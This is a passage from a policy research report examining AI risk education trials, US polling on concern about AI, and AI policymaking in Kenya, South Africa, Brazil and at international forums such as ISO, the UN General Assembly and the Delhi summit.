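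The result may not carry over to poorer countries. The message test covered only the United States. The researchers also drew on a separate survey of about 2,000 people in each of five high-income countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland). They call for comparative research in the "Global South".

The jobs theme is the most likely to work less well in poorer countries, because people in middle-income countries are less likely to expect AI to reduce employment and more likely to be unsure. A trader who has never had an employer may not care much about a message on redundancy. Fraud, one of South Africans' main fears, was not among the six themes. Signing a petition also means something different where people are afraid to criticise the government. The extinction theme might work slightly better than in the American sample, since poorer countries have younger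 populations, but that is a guess based on one age group in one country.

### Trials of teaching in India, Pakistan and Nigeria

In a randomised trial, researchers give a lesson to people chosen at random and compare them with people who did not get it. Several such trials have tested lessons on false news, the nearest well-tested subject to AI risk.

Andrew Guess and colleagues tested short tips on spotting false news (*A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, 2020). Sumitra Badrinathan tested an hour of in-person teaching during India's 2019 election (*Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*). Ayesha Ali and Ihsan Ayyub Qazi showed educational videos to people in Pakistani cities (*Countering misinformation on social media through educational interventions*). The largest of these trials, by Priyadarshi Amar, Badrinathan and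 colleagues, took place in schools in Bihar, a poor state in eastern India (*Countering Misinformation Early*).

| People taught | Lesson | Effect on telling true from false |
|---|---|---|
| Highly educated internet users in India | Written tips | 17.5% better, but not measurable several weeks later |
| A representative sample in rural northern India | Written tips | None |
| 1,224 people in Bihar | One hour in person | None on average |
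| People with few digital skills in urban Pakistan | General videos | None |
| The same population in Pakistan | Videos plus feedback on each person's own mistakes | 0.14 standard deviations better |
| 13,500 school students in Bihar | Classes over about four months | Better, and still better four months later |

A gain of 0.14 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of a group to about the 56th percentile, which is small but cheap to achieve. The school programme did more. Students relied less on unreliable sources, and their parents, who had not attended any sessions, also became better at spotting false claims.

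Longer teaching and personal feedback seem to help. However, the Bihar trials differed in more than length, since one taught adults during an election and the other taught teenagers about health. Badrinathan also found that supporters of the ruling party became worse at recognising false stories that suited their party. An AI campaign could provoke the same reaction if people associate its message with one political side, for example when it criticises a surveillance system that a popular government has bought.

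*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a 2025 World Bank report by Martín De Simone and colleagues, deals more directly with AI. Secondary-school students in Nigeria who used Microsoft's Copilot for English lessons over six weeks scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than other students on a test that combined English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. This shows that students can learn about AI in a short programme. But the programme taught them to use a chatbot, so the result does not show whether they could judge an AI system that somebody else used on them.

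Teaching people to spot false news is also simpler than teaching AI risk literacy. A headline is usually either true or false, but AI risk literacy includes questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a ministry should use software to choose which welfare claims to investigate. Even right answers can go out of date. Teaching people to recognise cloned voices by their odd pauses stops working once the software improves, though teaching them to hang up and call the relative back remains useful.

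### Awareness and concern in the United States

Some people think American polls already show how awareness affects views of AI. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI nearly doubled between 2022 and 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026). Over the same period, the share who are more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 52%. Hindustan Times' *Is AI a 'first world problem' right now?* concludes that "rising awareness adds to apprehensions".

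The dates do not fit this well. The table uses data from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) on the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Year | All adults | Aged 18 to 29 | Aged 50 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% |
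| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% |

The whole national rise in concern happened between mid-December 2022 and early August 2023, going by the survey dates in Pew Research Center (2026). Unless awareness also grew almost entirely in those eight months, Americans kept hearing more about AI for three years without becoming more worried overall. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern has fallen by 12 points since 2023.

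Something else could have raised both figures. ChatGPT came out two weeks before the December 2022 survey, and in May 2023 well-known researchers and company heads signed a public warning about extinction. The news may have made people both more aware and more worried, or worried people may have started to read more about AI. The share of Americans who use chatbots also rose, from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), although the question changed slightly.

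The idea that awareness raises concern fits young Americans better. Their awareness has grown more than older people's, and their concern is still rising. But they are also the people looking for their first jobs, which gives them another reason to worry.

Comparisons between people also give mixed results. In many countries in 2025, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than others to be mainly excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little (Pew Research Center, 2025). Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports that general concern is much less closely tied to national income than expectations about jobs are. All these surveys compare groups that differ in age, schooling and income, so they can't show whether a workshop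 in Kenya would make people more worried.

### Replacing one uninformed view with another

A campaign can change people's opinions without improving their understanding. For example, someone may arrive at a workshop believing AI is always right and leave believing it is always dangerous.

Suppose a trader listens to ten real and ten cloned voice recordings. Before a lesson, the trader calls five of the clones and two of the real voices fake, and so gets 13 of the 20 right. After the lesson, the trader calls nine clones and seven real voices fake, and gets 12 right. An organiser who counted only the clones would see a large improvement, although the trader now distrusts most genuine calls from relatives. Guess and colleagues found a mild version of this effect. Their tips reduced belief in accurate headlines, but reduced belief in false ones more, so people still judged better overall.

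The choice of message can cause the same problem. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, and acknowledge that such stories make people think an outcome is more common than it may be. This helps a campaign that wants signatures but is a defect in one that wants informed debate, unless the organisers also explain how rare the cases are. ILINA's fellowship topic, how to make governments more concerned, has a similar weakness. It rests on the assumption that governments are not concerned enough, and ILINA would reward exaggeration if it judged the work by how worried officials became.

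Still, people whom no campaign reaches do not have neutral views, because they hear about AI from companies that sell it and governments that present it as the way to economic growth. A workshop that gives them only the case against AI may therefore leave them better informed, though organisers could avoid being one-sided by presenting both cases and comparing AI's errors with human ones.

### What a good trial would measure

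Organisers of a workshop for market traders on cloned voices and loan scoring could draw lots among villages, so that half get the workshop now and the rest a year later. Choosing whole villages rather than individual traders matters because people talk to their neighbours, as the Bihar students talked to their parents. If neighbours in the comparison group learned the lesson too, the workshop would look less effective than it was.

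The trial would need many more people than Condor Camp had. Say 30% of traders would already ring a relative back before sending money, and the organisers hope to raise that to 40%. They would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. People in the same village resemble each other, so sampling 20 people from one village provides less information than sampling 20 strangers. If the correlation within villages is 0.05, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 690 people per group, spread across 35 villages.

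Organisers should test whether traders can recognise cloned recordings without mistaking real ones for clones, whether they know that software may have scored their loan application, and whether they know where to complain. They should also ask about people's hopes as well as their fears, and the reasons for their answers. If participants consent at the start, researchers could ring them several months later with a harmless imitation of a scam. How participants respond to the call is better evidence than what they say they would do.

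Two extra groups would help settle earlier disputes over local and imported risks. One could spend the same time learning to use a chatbot, which would show whether ordinary AI training already teaches people caution. Members of the other could describe what has gone wrong in their own lives before hearing any standard list of harms. If they raised different problems from the traders who heard the list first, organisers would know that the order of the session affects which risks people name.

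Organisers of a public policy discussion could borrow from deliberative polling, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and answers the same survey before and after. A comparison group should answer both surveys without attending. Researchers should also record whether anybody later complains to a lender or speaks at a hearing, since a trader can learn a lot about loan scoring and still think complaining is pointless.

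## Whether local discussion has changed national policy

Governments in lower-income countries have published many AI documents since 2023, and ministers often promise that public views will shape them. Rules or decisions that changed because someone outside government asked are much harder to find.

### What African governments write and say

Iluobe and Selvan reject the idea that AI safety is a luxury poor states can postpone. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten African governments and the African Union, made between 2023 and 2026, and also read national AI strategies and policy frameworks. They give the number of countries as twelve in one place and thirteen in another, and their table lists thirteen plus the African Union. They rated every document by hand because there were too few for software to sort reliably.

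All 13 national strategies rated high for emphasis on development. For emphasis on safety, which in this coding includes ethics and governance, Nigeria's and Morocco's strategies rated high, four rated medium to high, South Africa's rated medium and the other six rated low. The table compares safety ratings for the governments that appear in both sets of documents.

| Government | Safety in its strategy | Safety in its speeches and statements |
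|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Ghana | Medium to high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium to high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium to high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium to high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |
| African Union | Medium to high | Medium to high |

In four of the nine countries, leaders gave safety less attention in speeches than officials had given it in the strategy. A long document has room for a chapter on ethics, while a minister opening a technology fair has only a few minutes to address investors. The speech ratings are rough because they rest on 35 items from 11 governments and bodies, or about three each, so one unusual speech could change a rating.

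The risks that governments mention are mostly near-term, such as disinformation, privacy, biased software, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Nigeria's strategy includes a formal method for assessing risks. Iluobe and Selvan found very little about advanced AI, and single out Morocco as the country that has stressed its dangers most. They think near-term risks get more attention because they have identifiable victims and fit existing laws. Politicians also have a personal interest in some of these risks, since deepfakes can target them.

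Iluobe and Selvan's conclusion that governments give longer-term dangers no attention at all is too strong for their own evidence. Kenya's strategy discusses "data colonialism" and the power of large platforms. Both are about dependence and concentrated power, which Iluobe and Selvan class as long-term dangers.

The African Union's non-binding Continental AI Strategy, adopted in July 2024, covers advanced AI in slightly more detail. One of its 15 areas for action is technical standards for safe and secure AI. Here the Union asks governments to write flexible rules for "advanced and complex" systems, and proposes a yearly conference on AI safety and a group of experts on AI, peace and security. The Union has since appointed the experts, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* also criticises the strategy for offering few technical measures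 against dangers it acknowledges, such as disinformation. The Union began implementing the strategy in 2025 and plans a review in 2027, The Standard reports.

### What the Global Index measures

The Global Index on Responsible AI measures whether governments act on what they publish. For the second edition, released in July 2026, its organisers hired a local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. The results are in the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

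The average country scored about 35 out of 100 on the index. Africa averaged 21.79 and Europe 54.23, according to Diff. Only six of the 39 African countries beat the world average: Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco. National frameworks in the "Global South" covered 4.7 of the index's topics on average, up from 2.5 in the first edition, while those in the "Global North" covered 11.1, up from 8.2. The Center points out that coverage grew by 88% in the South and 35% in the North. However, the gap between the two groups widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4.

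About 78% of the southern frameworks are non-binding, compared with 42% in the north. In Africa, the experts found evidence that governments had implemented about 66% of frameworks on work and skills but only 20% of those on ethics and sustainability.

In the index, only 36 of the 135 countries have a working way for civil society groups to take part in governing AI. Consultations with a range of interested groups appear just 31 times in its evidence on implementation worldwide.

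The 26.8% figure in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* comes from the first edition of the same index, in which researchers found activity on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI in 11 of the 41 African countries they assessed. A country could qualify through a government framework, a government action or the work of a non-government group, so a single university project might have been enough. Kenya was the only country with all three, and its framework was a passage in a general digital plan calling for a future AI strategy that would keep systems safe.

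The researchers collected this evidence between November 2021 and November 2023, before the African Union adopted its AI strategy and most African countries had one. The figure is therefore weak evidence about African governments in 2026. It probably also overstated what governments were doing at the time, because it included work by people outside government.

### Why documents cannot show influence

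None of these ratings shows whether public discussion changed policy. A strategy's paragraph on biased software would read the same whether a consumer group campaigned for it, a consultant expected donors to look for it, or an official copied it from a foreign law. Iluobe and Selvan note a related limit of their own method, which measures how governments present AI and not what they carry out.

Researchers can also cite a policy after the government has dropped it. In a June 2026 paper, Agbeyangi and Lukose point to South Africa's draft AI policy as a sign of good governance, although the minister responsible had withdrawn it in April.

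In *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa*, Diallo, Smith and colleagues (2024) compared the laws and strategies of Mauritius, Egypt, Kenya and Angola with their scores in a well-known index of governments' readiness for AI. They found that some low scores reflected missing data. For example, the source for the index's open-data indicator covered only 23 African states, and the index gave the others zero. Mauritius ranked first in Africa, but they judged its data-protection law weak and hard to enforce.

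Reading the laws corrected the scores but rarely showed who had asked for the laws. The Mauritian case comes closest to showing this, because civil society groups there had complained about the government's access to street-camera footage and about a rule that made mobile users register again without learning how the state would store their data. Diallo and colleagues found no sign that the government had amended the law in response.

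To trace the influence of local discussion, a researcher has to find who raised an issue, how they raised it, and which text or decision changed afterwards. It helps to know whether an earlier draft lacked the provision and whether a foreign law already contained it. Three countries, Kenya, South Africa and Brazil, have had enough public argument about AI for a researcher to attempt this.

### Kenya: a bill, a rival policy and workers in court

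President William Ruto told Kenya's technology ministry to draft AI legislation in September 2023, according to Diallo and colleagues. Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* reports that Kenya published a national AI strategy in March 2025, with an estimated cost of 152 billion shillings (roughly $1.2 billion) over five years, but that the 2026/27 budget has no money specifically for it.

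The AI bill that reached Kenya's Senate in 2026 came from one senator, Karen Nyamu. It would create an AI commissioner and regulate systems according to their level of risk. Nyamu said Kenyans could not keep consuming AI without regulating it, and worried about AI-generated content, lost jobs and the use of people's faces and voices without their control. Ordinary people report similar fears in polls.

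The ministry was meanwhile writing its own policy, which proposed oversight that could overlap with the commissioner's. In December 2026 a Senate committee recommended dropping the bill and waiting for a national policy, according to *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026). If senators follow this advice, they will have chosen a non-binding policy over demands for a binding law and a dedicated regulator.

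The ministry asked for the public's views, and the minister, William Kabogo, said they would influence how Kenya develops and governs AI, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Kahawatungu's *Govt Invites Public Submissions on AI and Emerging Technologies Policy* (2026) reports that the ministry published its notice on 21 July and set a deadline of 4 August. People had two weeks to read the draft and fill in a set template. A committee had written the draft, and the comments went to a committee with the same remit as the policy. Kenya's constitution requires public participation, so the ministry would have had to consult even if nobody had campaigned for it. Nobody can check what the comments changed until the ministry publishes a final version.

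Kenyans also disagree about whom to consult. Laban Ayiro, vice-chancellor of Daystar University in Nairobi, warned at a meeting there that "a hall of people who lack knowledge in AI" would give obvious answers, according to The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*. He has a point about technical questions, such as how to test a model for hacking skills, but not about the use of AI in lending or welfare, where the people affected often know best what goes wrong.

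Data workers in Kenya have taken their complaints to court. Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for the outsourcing company Sama, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022 over working conditions and psychological harm. More than 180 other moderators sued the following year over their dismissal, and workers voted to form a union. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over a foreign company, but Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected this in September 2024 and allowed the cases to continue.

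In this dispute, workers raised the problem, took it to the courts and won a ruling that a foreign technology company can face trial in Kenya. The ruling does not award them anything, but it matters for every company that outsources data work there.

Local action did affect policy, but it prompted the government to side with employers. In December 2024 Ruto promised outsourcing companies a change in the law to protect them from such cases.

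In 2023 former data labellers asked parliament to investigate their working conditions and regulate outsourced work, but these demands are hard to find in the AI documents. Nyamu's reasons for the bill, as Capital FM reports them, concern jobs AI may remove, not the conditions of people who help build it. Kenya's strategy lists lost jobs and platform power as problems, but nothing connects those passages to the workers' campaign.

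### South Africa: a draft that lasted 16 days

South Africa had the longest public discussion of the three before it produced a formal draft. The technology department released a discussion document in April 2024 and then a policy framework for comment. Mzekandaba (2025) reports in *Malatsi vows to finalise SA's AI policy* that the minister, Solly Malatsi, later complained that consultation often delays policy "unnecessarily".

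Officials said public comments stressed safe handling of data, privacy rules that match the level of risk, and links to existing laws on cybercrime and consumer protection (ITWeb, 2025). The department listed privacy among its priorities. The comments may have influenced that choice, but the department was describing its own consultation and would probably have listed privacy anyway.

South Africa's government published its draft AI policy on 10 April 2026 and gave the public until 10 June to comment, about four times as long as Kenya allowed. The draft proposed a national AI commission, an ethics board, a regulator and tax breaks for companies, according to CNA's *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*.

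The news site News24 then found that several academic sources in the draft did not exist (ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026)). The activist Zackie Achmat published part of a letter that named six of them (TechnoMag's *SA Minister Withdraws National AI Policy Draft, AI Actually Wrote It*). On 26 April, 16 days after publication, Malatsi withdrew the draft, citing these "revelations" (SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026)). He said the most likely explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated references without checking them.

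This is the clearest case in any of the three countries of outside scrutiny changing a government decision on AI policy. Records show who raised the problem, how they raised it and what the government decided, and the minister gave their discovery as the reason. Malatsi's office had read the draft closely but never checked the bibliography, according to iAfrica's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, so the mistake would probably have remained if outsiders had not found it.

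However, the scrutiny led to the document's withdrawal but did not change its ideas. Nobody had to defend or drop the proposed regulator, and the withdrawal ended the comment period more than six weeks early. Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that officials could rework the policy (SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026)).

The second attempt has been less open. The redraft will stay private until Cabinet approves it for comment, which will not happen before March 2027, according to iAfrica's *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*. Earlier targets were November 2026 and then January 2027. The drafting team comes from several departments and the State Security Agency. Malatsi also appointed seven independent experts, who sent written advice. In November a parliamentary committee expected a progress report, but the officials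 who attended said they had no mandate to give one (iAfrica's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*).

The expert panel may have some influence. The first draft proposed seven new institutions, and the panel has discussed giving most of their work to existing bodies, according to HeadTopics' *Expert Panel Warns AI Will Cost Many Jobs*. But the department had already concluded that the new institutions were not very feasible, so dropping them would not prove that the panel changed the department's mind.

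The demand most likely to go unmet concerns jobs. Losing work to machines was one of the main fears in the national survey of social attitudes, and the panel's chair, Benjamin Rosman, expects AI to destroy a very large number of jobs, but he says there is too little evidence for the policy to deal with the subject fully. The lack of evidence is a fair reason not to promise a particular remedy, but a weaker reason to leave a gap, since the policy could at least commit the government to collecting the evidence.

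Rosman also says that the government may ignore the panel, and that its members may publicly criticise anything they saw. If the members do, outsiders can compare the panel's advice with the result, which is rarely possible when governments consult experts.

### Brazil: hearings, payment for artists and a stalled bill

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, is the most ambitious of the three countries' efforts. In 2021 the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, passed a short bill of mostly general principles. The Senate then appointed a commission of 18 legal experts, who held public hearings with dozens of specialists in 2022 and took written submissions. Their text became the basis of the new bill, which gives people rights when AI affects them and puts heavier duties on riskier systems. The Senate passed it in December 2024.

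The change from a list of principles to enforceable rights came after the hearings, so the hearings may have caused it. But the commission's members were lawyers who knew the European Union's proposed AI Act, which also sorts systems by risk, so they might have written something similar without the hearings.

The copyright rules are easier to trace to people in Brazil, where musicians, other artists and publishers campaigned for them. Under the Senate's version, as described in The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), developers would have to publish a summary of the protected works they used and pay the owners, who could negotiate individually or as a group and, in many cases, refuse permission. Universities, museums and libraries could still mine data for non-commercial research. Most of the law would take effect two years after publication, but the payment rules would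 start after 180 days and the duty to publish a summary would start immediately.

Other groups did worse. Digital-rights campaigners wanted a complete ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places. The Senate prohibited it in general but allowed exceptions for purposes such as finding suspects, the main reason police want it. Before the vote, senators also removed the systems that choose what people see on social media from the list of high-risk AI, after opposition members objected. Artists were probably helped by having famous supporters and a precise request, while people wrongly identified by a camera have no union to represent them and no royalties to negotiate.

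None of this is law yet. The Chamber received the bill in March 2025. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, said progress depended on first reaching an understanding with the Senate (Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). In July Congress put off the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 5 November the committee was still waiting for an opinion from Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge of the bill, The Rio Times reports. About 40 related bills are attached to the bill, and any change the Chamber makes will send it back to the Senate.

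The Chamber has moved faster on another technology bill. On 3 December it voted by 311 to 160 for a bill on competition in digital markets that the government had proposed only in 2025, according to Jornal do Brasil's *Câmara aprova projeto que cria regras para big techs e mercado digital* (2026). Deputies first raised the number of conditions a company must meet to be designated for special rules from four to six. The AI bill, by contrast, began in the Senate. Government backing may matter more to a bill's progress than the amount of public discussion about it.

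Brazil's courts have acted on AI before Congress has. Startupi reports that the electoral court set strict requirements for AI in the 2026 elections, effective immediately. This fits Iluobe and Selvan's observation that governments are quickest to pay attention to dangers that threaten politicians. Newspaper publishers have also won an injunction against Meta in São Paulo under existing copyright law. Like the Kenyan moderators, they got a decision from judges sooner than from lawmakers.

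At a conference in November, Ribeiro also mentioned the most extreme risk, saying that leaders of large AI companies, including American ones, were worried about losing control of the technology (Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026)). The concern had reached a senior Brazilian legislator, but Ribeiro attributed it to foreign executives, not to anyone in Brazil.

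### Foreign models, donors and investors

The table compares the main rules and decisions in these cases with the European Union's AI Act to check whether they follow a foreign model.

| Rule or decision | Is it in the EU's AI Act? | Who pressed for it locally | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting AI by level of risk (Kenyan and Brazilian bills) | Yes | A senator in Kenya, legal experts in Brazil | Largely the European model |
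| Telling people when they are dealing with AI (Kenya's draft policy) | Yes | No known campaign | Probably foreign models |
| Publishing a summary of training material (Brazilian bill) | Yes | Artists and publishers | Both are possible |
| Paying for training material (Brazilian bill) | No | Artists and publishers | Their campaign |
| Withdrawing the draft policy (South Africa) | Does not apply | Journalists and an activist | Their discovery |

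Copying from European law explains much of the general structure, while the influence of local groups is easiest to see in rules that have no European equivalent. Even the payment rule is not purely Brazilian, because musicians and publishers in many countries have made similar demands. Copying can be a reasonable choice for a legislature with few specialists, and public debate may determine which parts it keeps.

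The lack of a foreign precedent can also count against a local proposal. Khanyisani Xulu, a researcher for South Africa's parliamentary committee, proposed an AI Act that would require independent audits and explanations of how high-impact systems reached their results. Xulu argued that the European law does not deal with this adequately and that South Africa could add it to global AI rules. One member of parliament objected that no other country had such a requirement. Legislators were also unsure that anyone could audit complex systems in practice, which is a better objection.

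Donors influence these debates mainly by paying for them. Canadian and British public money funded the Global Index, which is based on international agreements such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. A government may therefore score well by copying those agreements into its strategy without consulting anyone. Open Society Foundations supports the Samawati Collective's new council on AI in Africa, according to The Standard. In Nairobi, the British High Commissioner promoted cooperation on AI safety at the Daystar meeting, where researchers presented the International AI Safety Report. The report makes no policy recommendations, but such events can change which risks officials think about. Complaints from foreign-funded groups can still be local, since a Kenyan group with a European grant may be reporting what Kenyans told it.

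Some governments rely on outsiders more directly. Diallo and colleagues report that Angola, for example, signed agreements with the United Arab Emirates on its Digital Angola 2024 strategy.

Investors' influence is the hardest to measure. Malatsi has warned against using regulation to "stifle opportunity", and Ruto's promise to outsourcing companies shows that a president may side with employers even after workers have won in court. But companies can also make their case in private meetings, which leave fewer records than a hearing or a lawsuit. Public records therefore tend to show more of campaigners' influence than of lobbyists', which probably makes local discussion look more important than it is.

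If Kenya's ministry published the comments it received alongside the July draft and the final policy, anyone could see which requests it accepted. South Africa will be able to publish its expert panel's advice in the same way in 2027.

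## Whether lower-income countries have changed international rules

A ministry in Nairobi or Brasília can decide how its country's police use AI, but it has no authority over the companies that build frontier AI. To influence those companies, it has to work through international rules. Diplomats and researchers from lower-income countries now attend most of the meetings where governments discuss these rules, but attendance is weak evidence of influence, because a delegate can speak at a summit without affecting its outcome. A change to the text made at a delegate's request is better evidence, and the best evidence is that a company or another government then behaved differently.

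### Routes to influence

A country without frontier AI companies has five main ways to shape a rule:

- It can vote. In the UN General Assembly and in the main standards bodies each country has one vote, so Malawi's counts as much as the United States'.
- It can join a coalition. Many negotiations run by consensus, and a bloc that withholds its agreement can delay a text or extract changes.
- It can set conditions for selling in its market, for example by making a company test its chatbot in local languages before a ministry will buy it.
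- It can nominate experts to scientific panels, which influence what governments accept as fact.
- It can send people to standards committees, where they help write definitions and tests.

Market access gives big countries the most leverage. Anthropic said during the Delhi summit in February 2026 that India had become its second-largest market (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Burundi has no such leverage alone, so it depends more on votes, coalitions and committee seats. India may also gain influence from its data centres and engineers, as Abungu and colleagues argued, but few other lower-income countries have enough of either.

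### How a country votes on an AI standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards in a joint committee. The committee produced ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses. Each country takes part through one national body, such as the Kenya Bureau of Standards. Participating members must vote and contribute, while observers mostly follow the work.

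A standard goes through these stages:

1. Somebody, usually a national body, proposes it. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve, and at least five must each name an expert to work on it (four in a small committee).
2. The experts write a working draft. They take part as individuals and look for consensus instead of voting by country.
3. National bodies comment on a committee draft, and the experts answer the comments until the committee's leaders judge that there is consensus.
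4. National bodies vote on an enquiry draft over 12 weeks. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative.
5. They vote again, over eight weeks and under the same thresholds, on a final draft. The committee can skip this vote if it made no technical changes after the last one.
6. ISO and IEC publish the standard, often about three years after the proposal.

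Suppose 32 participating members and eight other national bodies vote on an enquiry draft. The draft passes only if at least 22 participating members vote for it and no more than ten of the 40 votes are negative. Eleven countries could therefore block it, and Africa alone has more than 50.

In practice, eleven poor countries would find this hard. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count, so a national body needs someone who has read and understood the draft even to vote no. By the time of the vote, experts have already made most of the choices over about three years of drafting meetings, which a bureau with one AI specialist cannot keep up with. Some of the poorest countries have a cheaper class of ISO membership that generally carries no vote on drafts.

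The choices made in early drafts can matter a good deal. At the UN's Geneva meeting in July 2026, Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys described an attempt to match different countries' rules automatically (United Nations, *Thematic discussion 3*, automatic transcript). He said that the ISO standard and the EU's AI Act both call for transparency, but the ISO standard means that people should be able to understand how a model reached its result, while the Act means evidence such as system logs. If a bank's software rejected a trader, an explanation would help the trader much more than a log file, so a consumer group would want a say in the definition.

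National standards bodies commonly set up domestic committees, with members from companies, universities and sometimes consumer groups, to decide how the country will vote on international standards. A campaigner who joins one can influence an international text without going abroad. Few awareness programmes mention this, perhaps because volunteers would find the work dull.

### What the Group of 77 can do with its numbers

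The Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, began with 77 members and has long listed 134. The list includes China, which calls itself a partner rather than a member, so the group issues statements as "the Group of 77 and China". The State of Palestine is also listed but is not a full UN member and cannot vote on resolutions. The rest hold 133 of the General Assembly's 193 votes, or 132 without China.

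Most resolutions need only a simple majority of the countries that vote yes or no. The UN Charter requires two-thirds for important questions such as peace and security, the budget and the admission of new members. If all 193 countries voted, two-thirds would be 129, four fewer votes than the group has, so it could pass even these resolutions alone.

The Group of 77 is a poor proxy for lower-income countries. It includes rich members such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and its members rarely all vote together. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay, a member of the group, voted against, and Tunisia, also a member, abstained. If all 27 EU countries, which had welcomed the panel, voted for it, then at most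 90 of the 117 votes came from the Group of 77, and at least 41 of its members did not vote.

The motion needed only 60 votes to pass, but UN General Assembly resolutions on subjects like AI are recommendations. The Assembly can create a panel and call meetings, but it cannot make governments or companies act on their conclusions. The American delegate called the panel and the new yearly UN meeting on AI a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The United States lost the vote, but the result did not oblige it to do anything.

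This weakness probably explains why the group seeks compromise even when it has enough votes to win. The resolution that set up the panel and the yearly meeting passed by consensus in August 2025. Iraq, speaking for the group, said that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not abandoned its core demands for training, funding and a real part in decisions (the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The group could easily have passed a resolution that rich countries opposed, but those countries would probably have offered less money and cooperation.

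### The Delhi summit

The AI Impact Summit in Delhi was the first international AI summit held in a lower-income country. Both the United States and China supported its declaration. This was a diplomatic success for India, because the United States and the United Kingdom had refused to sign the declaration from the previous summit, in Paris.

The declaration published by the AI Impact Summit (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It has one short passage on security, which recognises "industry-led voluntary measures", and nothing on losing control of AI, cyberattacks or deepfakes. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that people discussed such dangers urgently in the corridors but that they did not reach the official outcome. The signatories also favour "enhancing public awareness of AI capabilities", but don't mention awareness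 of its risks.

Sources differ slightly on how many signed the declaration. Nolan gives 88 countries and organisations, Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91, and the published list has 87 states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Twelve of the listed states are African, but South Africa and Nigeria, two of the continent's largest economies, are not on the list.

The speeches at the AI Impact Summit had almost no effect on its declaration. Officials in Brussels were circulating a revised draft on 10 February, eight days before the formal opening, and it differs from the final version only in small points of grammar (the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026)). Any influence came earlier, in private negotiations, which India was in the best position to use as host.

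India's clearer achievement is a separate set of voluntary promises by Indian and foreign AI companies. They agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, and to improve testing in under-represented languages and cultures, especially in the "Global South". Abhishek Singh, who leads the government's AI programme, linked the second promise to India's own situation, saying that the country has 22 official languages while developers mostly evaluate their models in English. An Indian official's team led the talks with the companies, so a lower-income government probably changed what they put in writing, helped by the size of its market.

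It is harder to show that the promise has changed what the companies do. OpenAI's main models had been closing the safety gap between English and African languages for several generations before the summit, so further progress would not prove that the promise worked. Better evidence would be a company publishing results in languages it used to skip, or improving its cheap models, where Akinode and colleagues found some of the largest gaps. The promise sets no deadline, number of languages or penalty. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, nevertheless told Nolan he hoped it would start a process leading to binding agreements.

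### The UN's scientific panel

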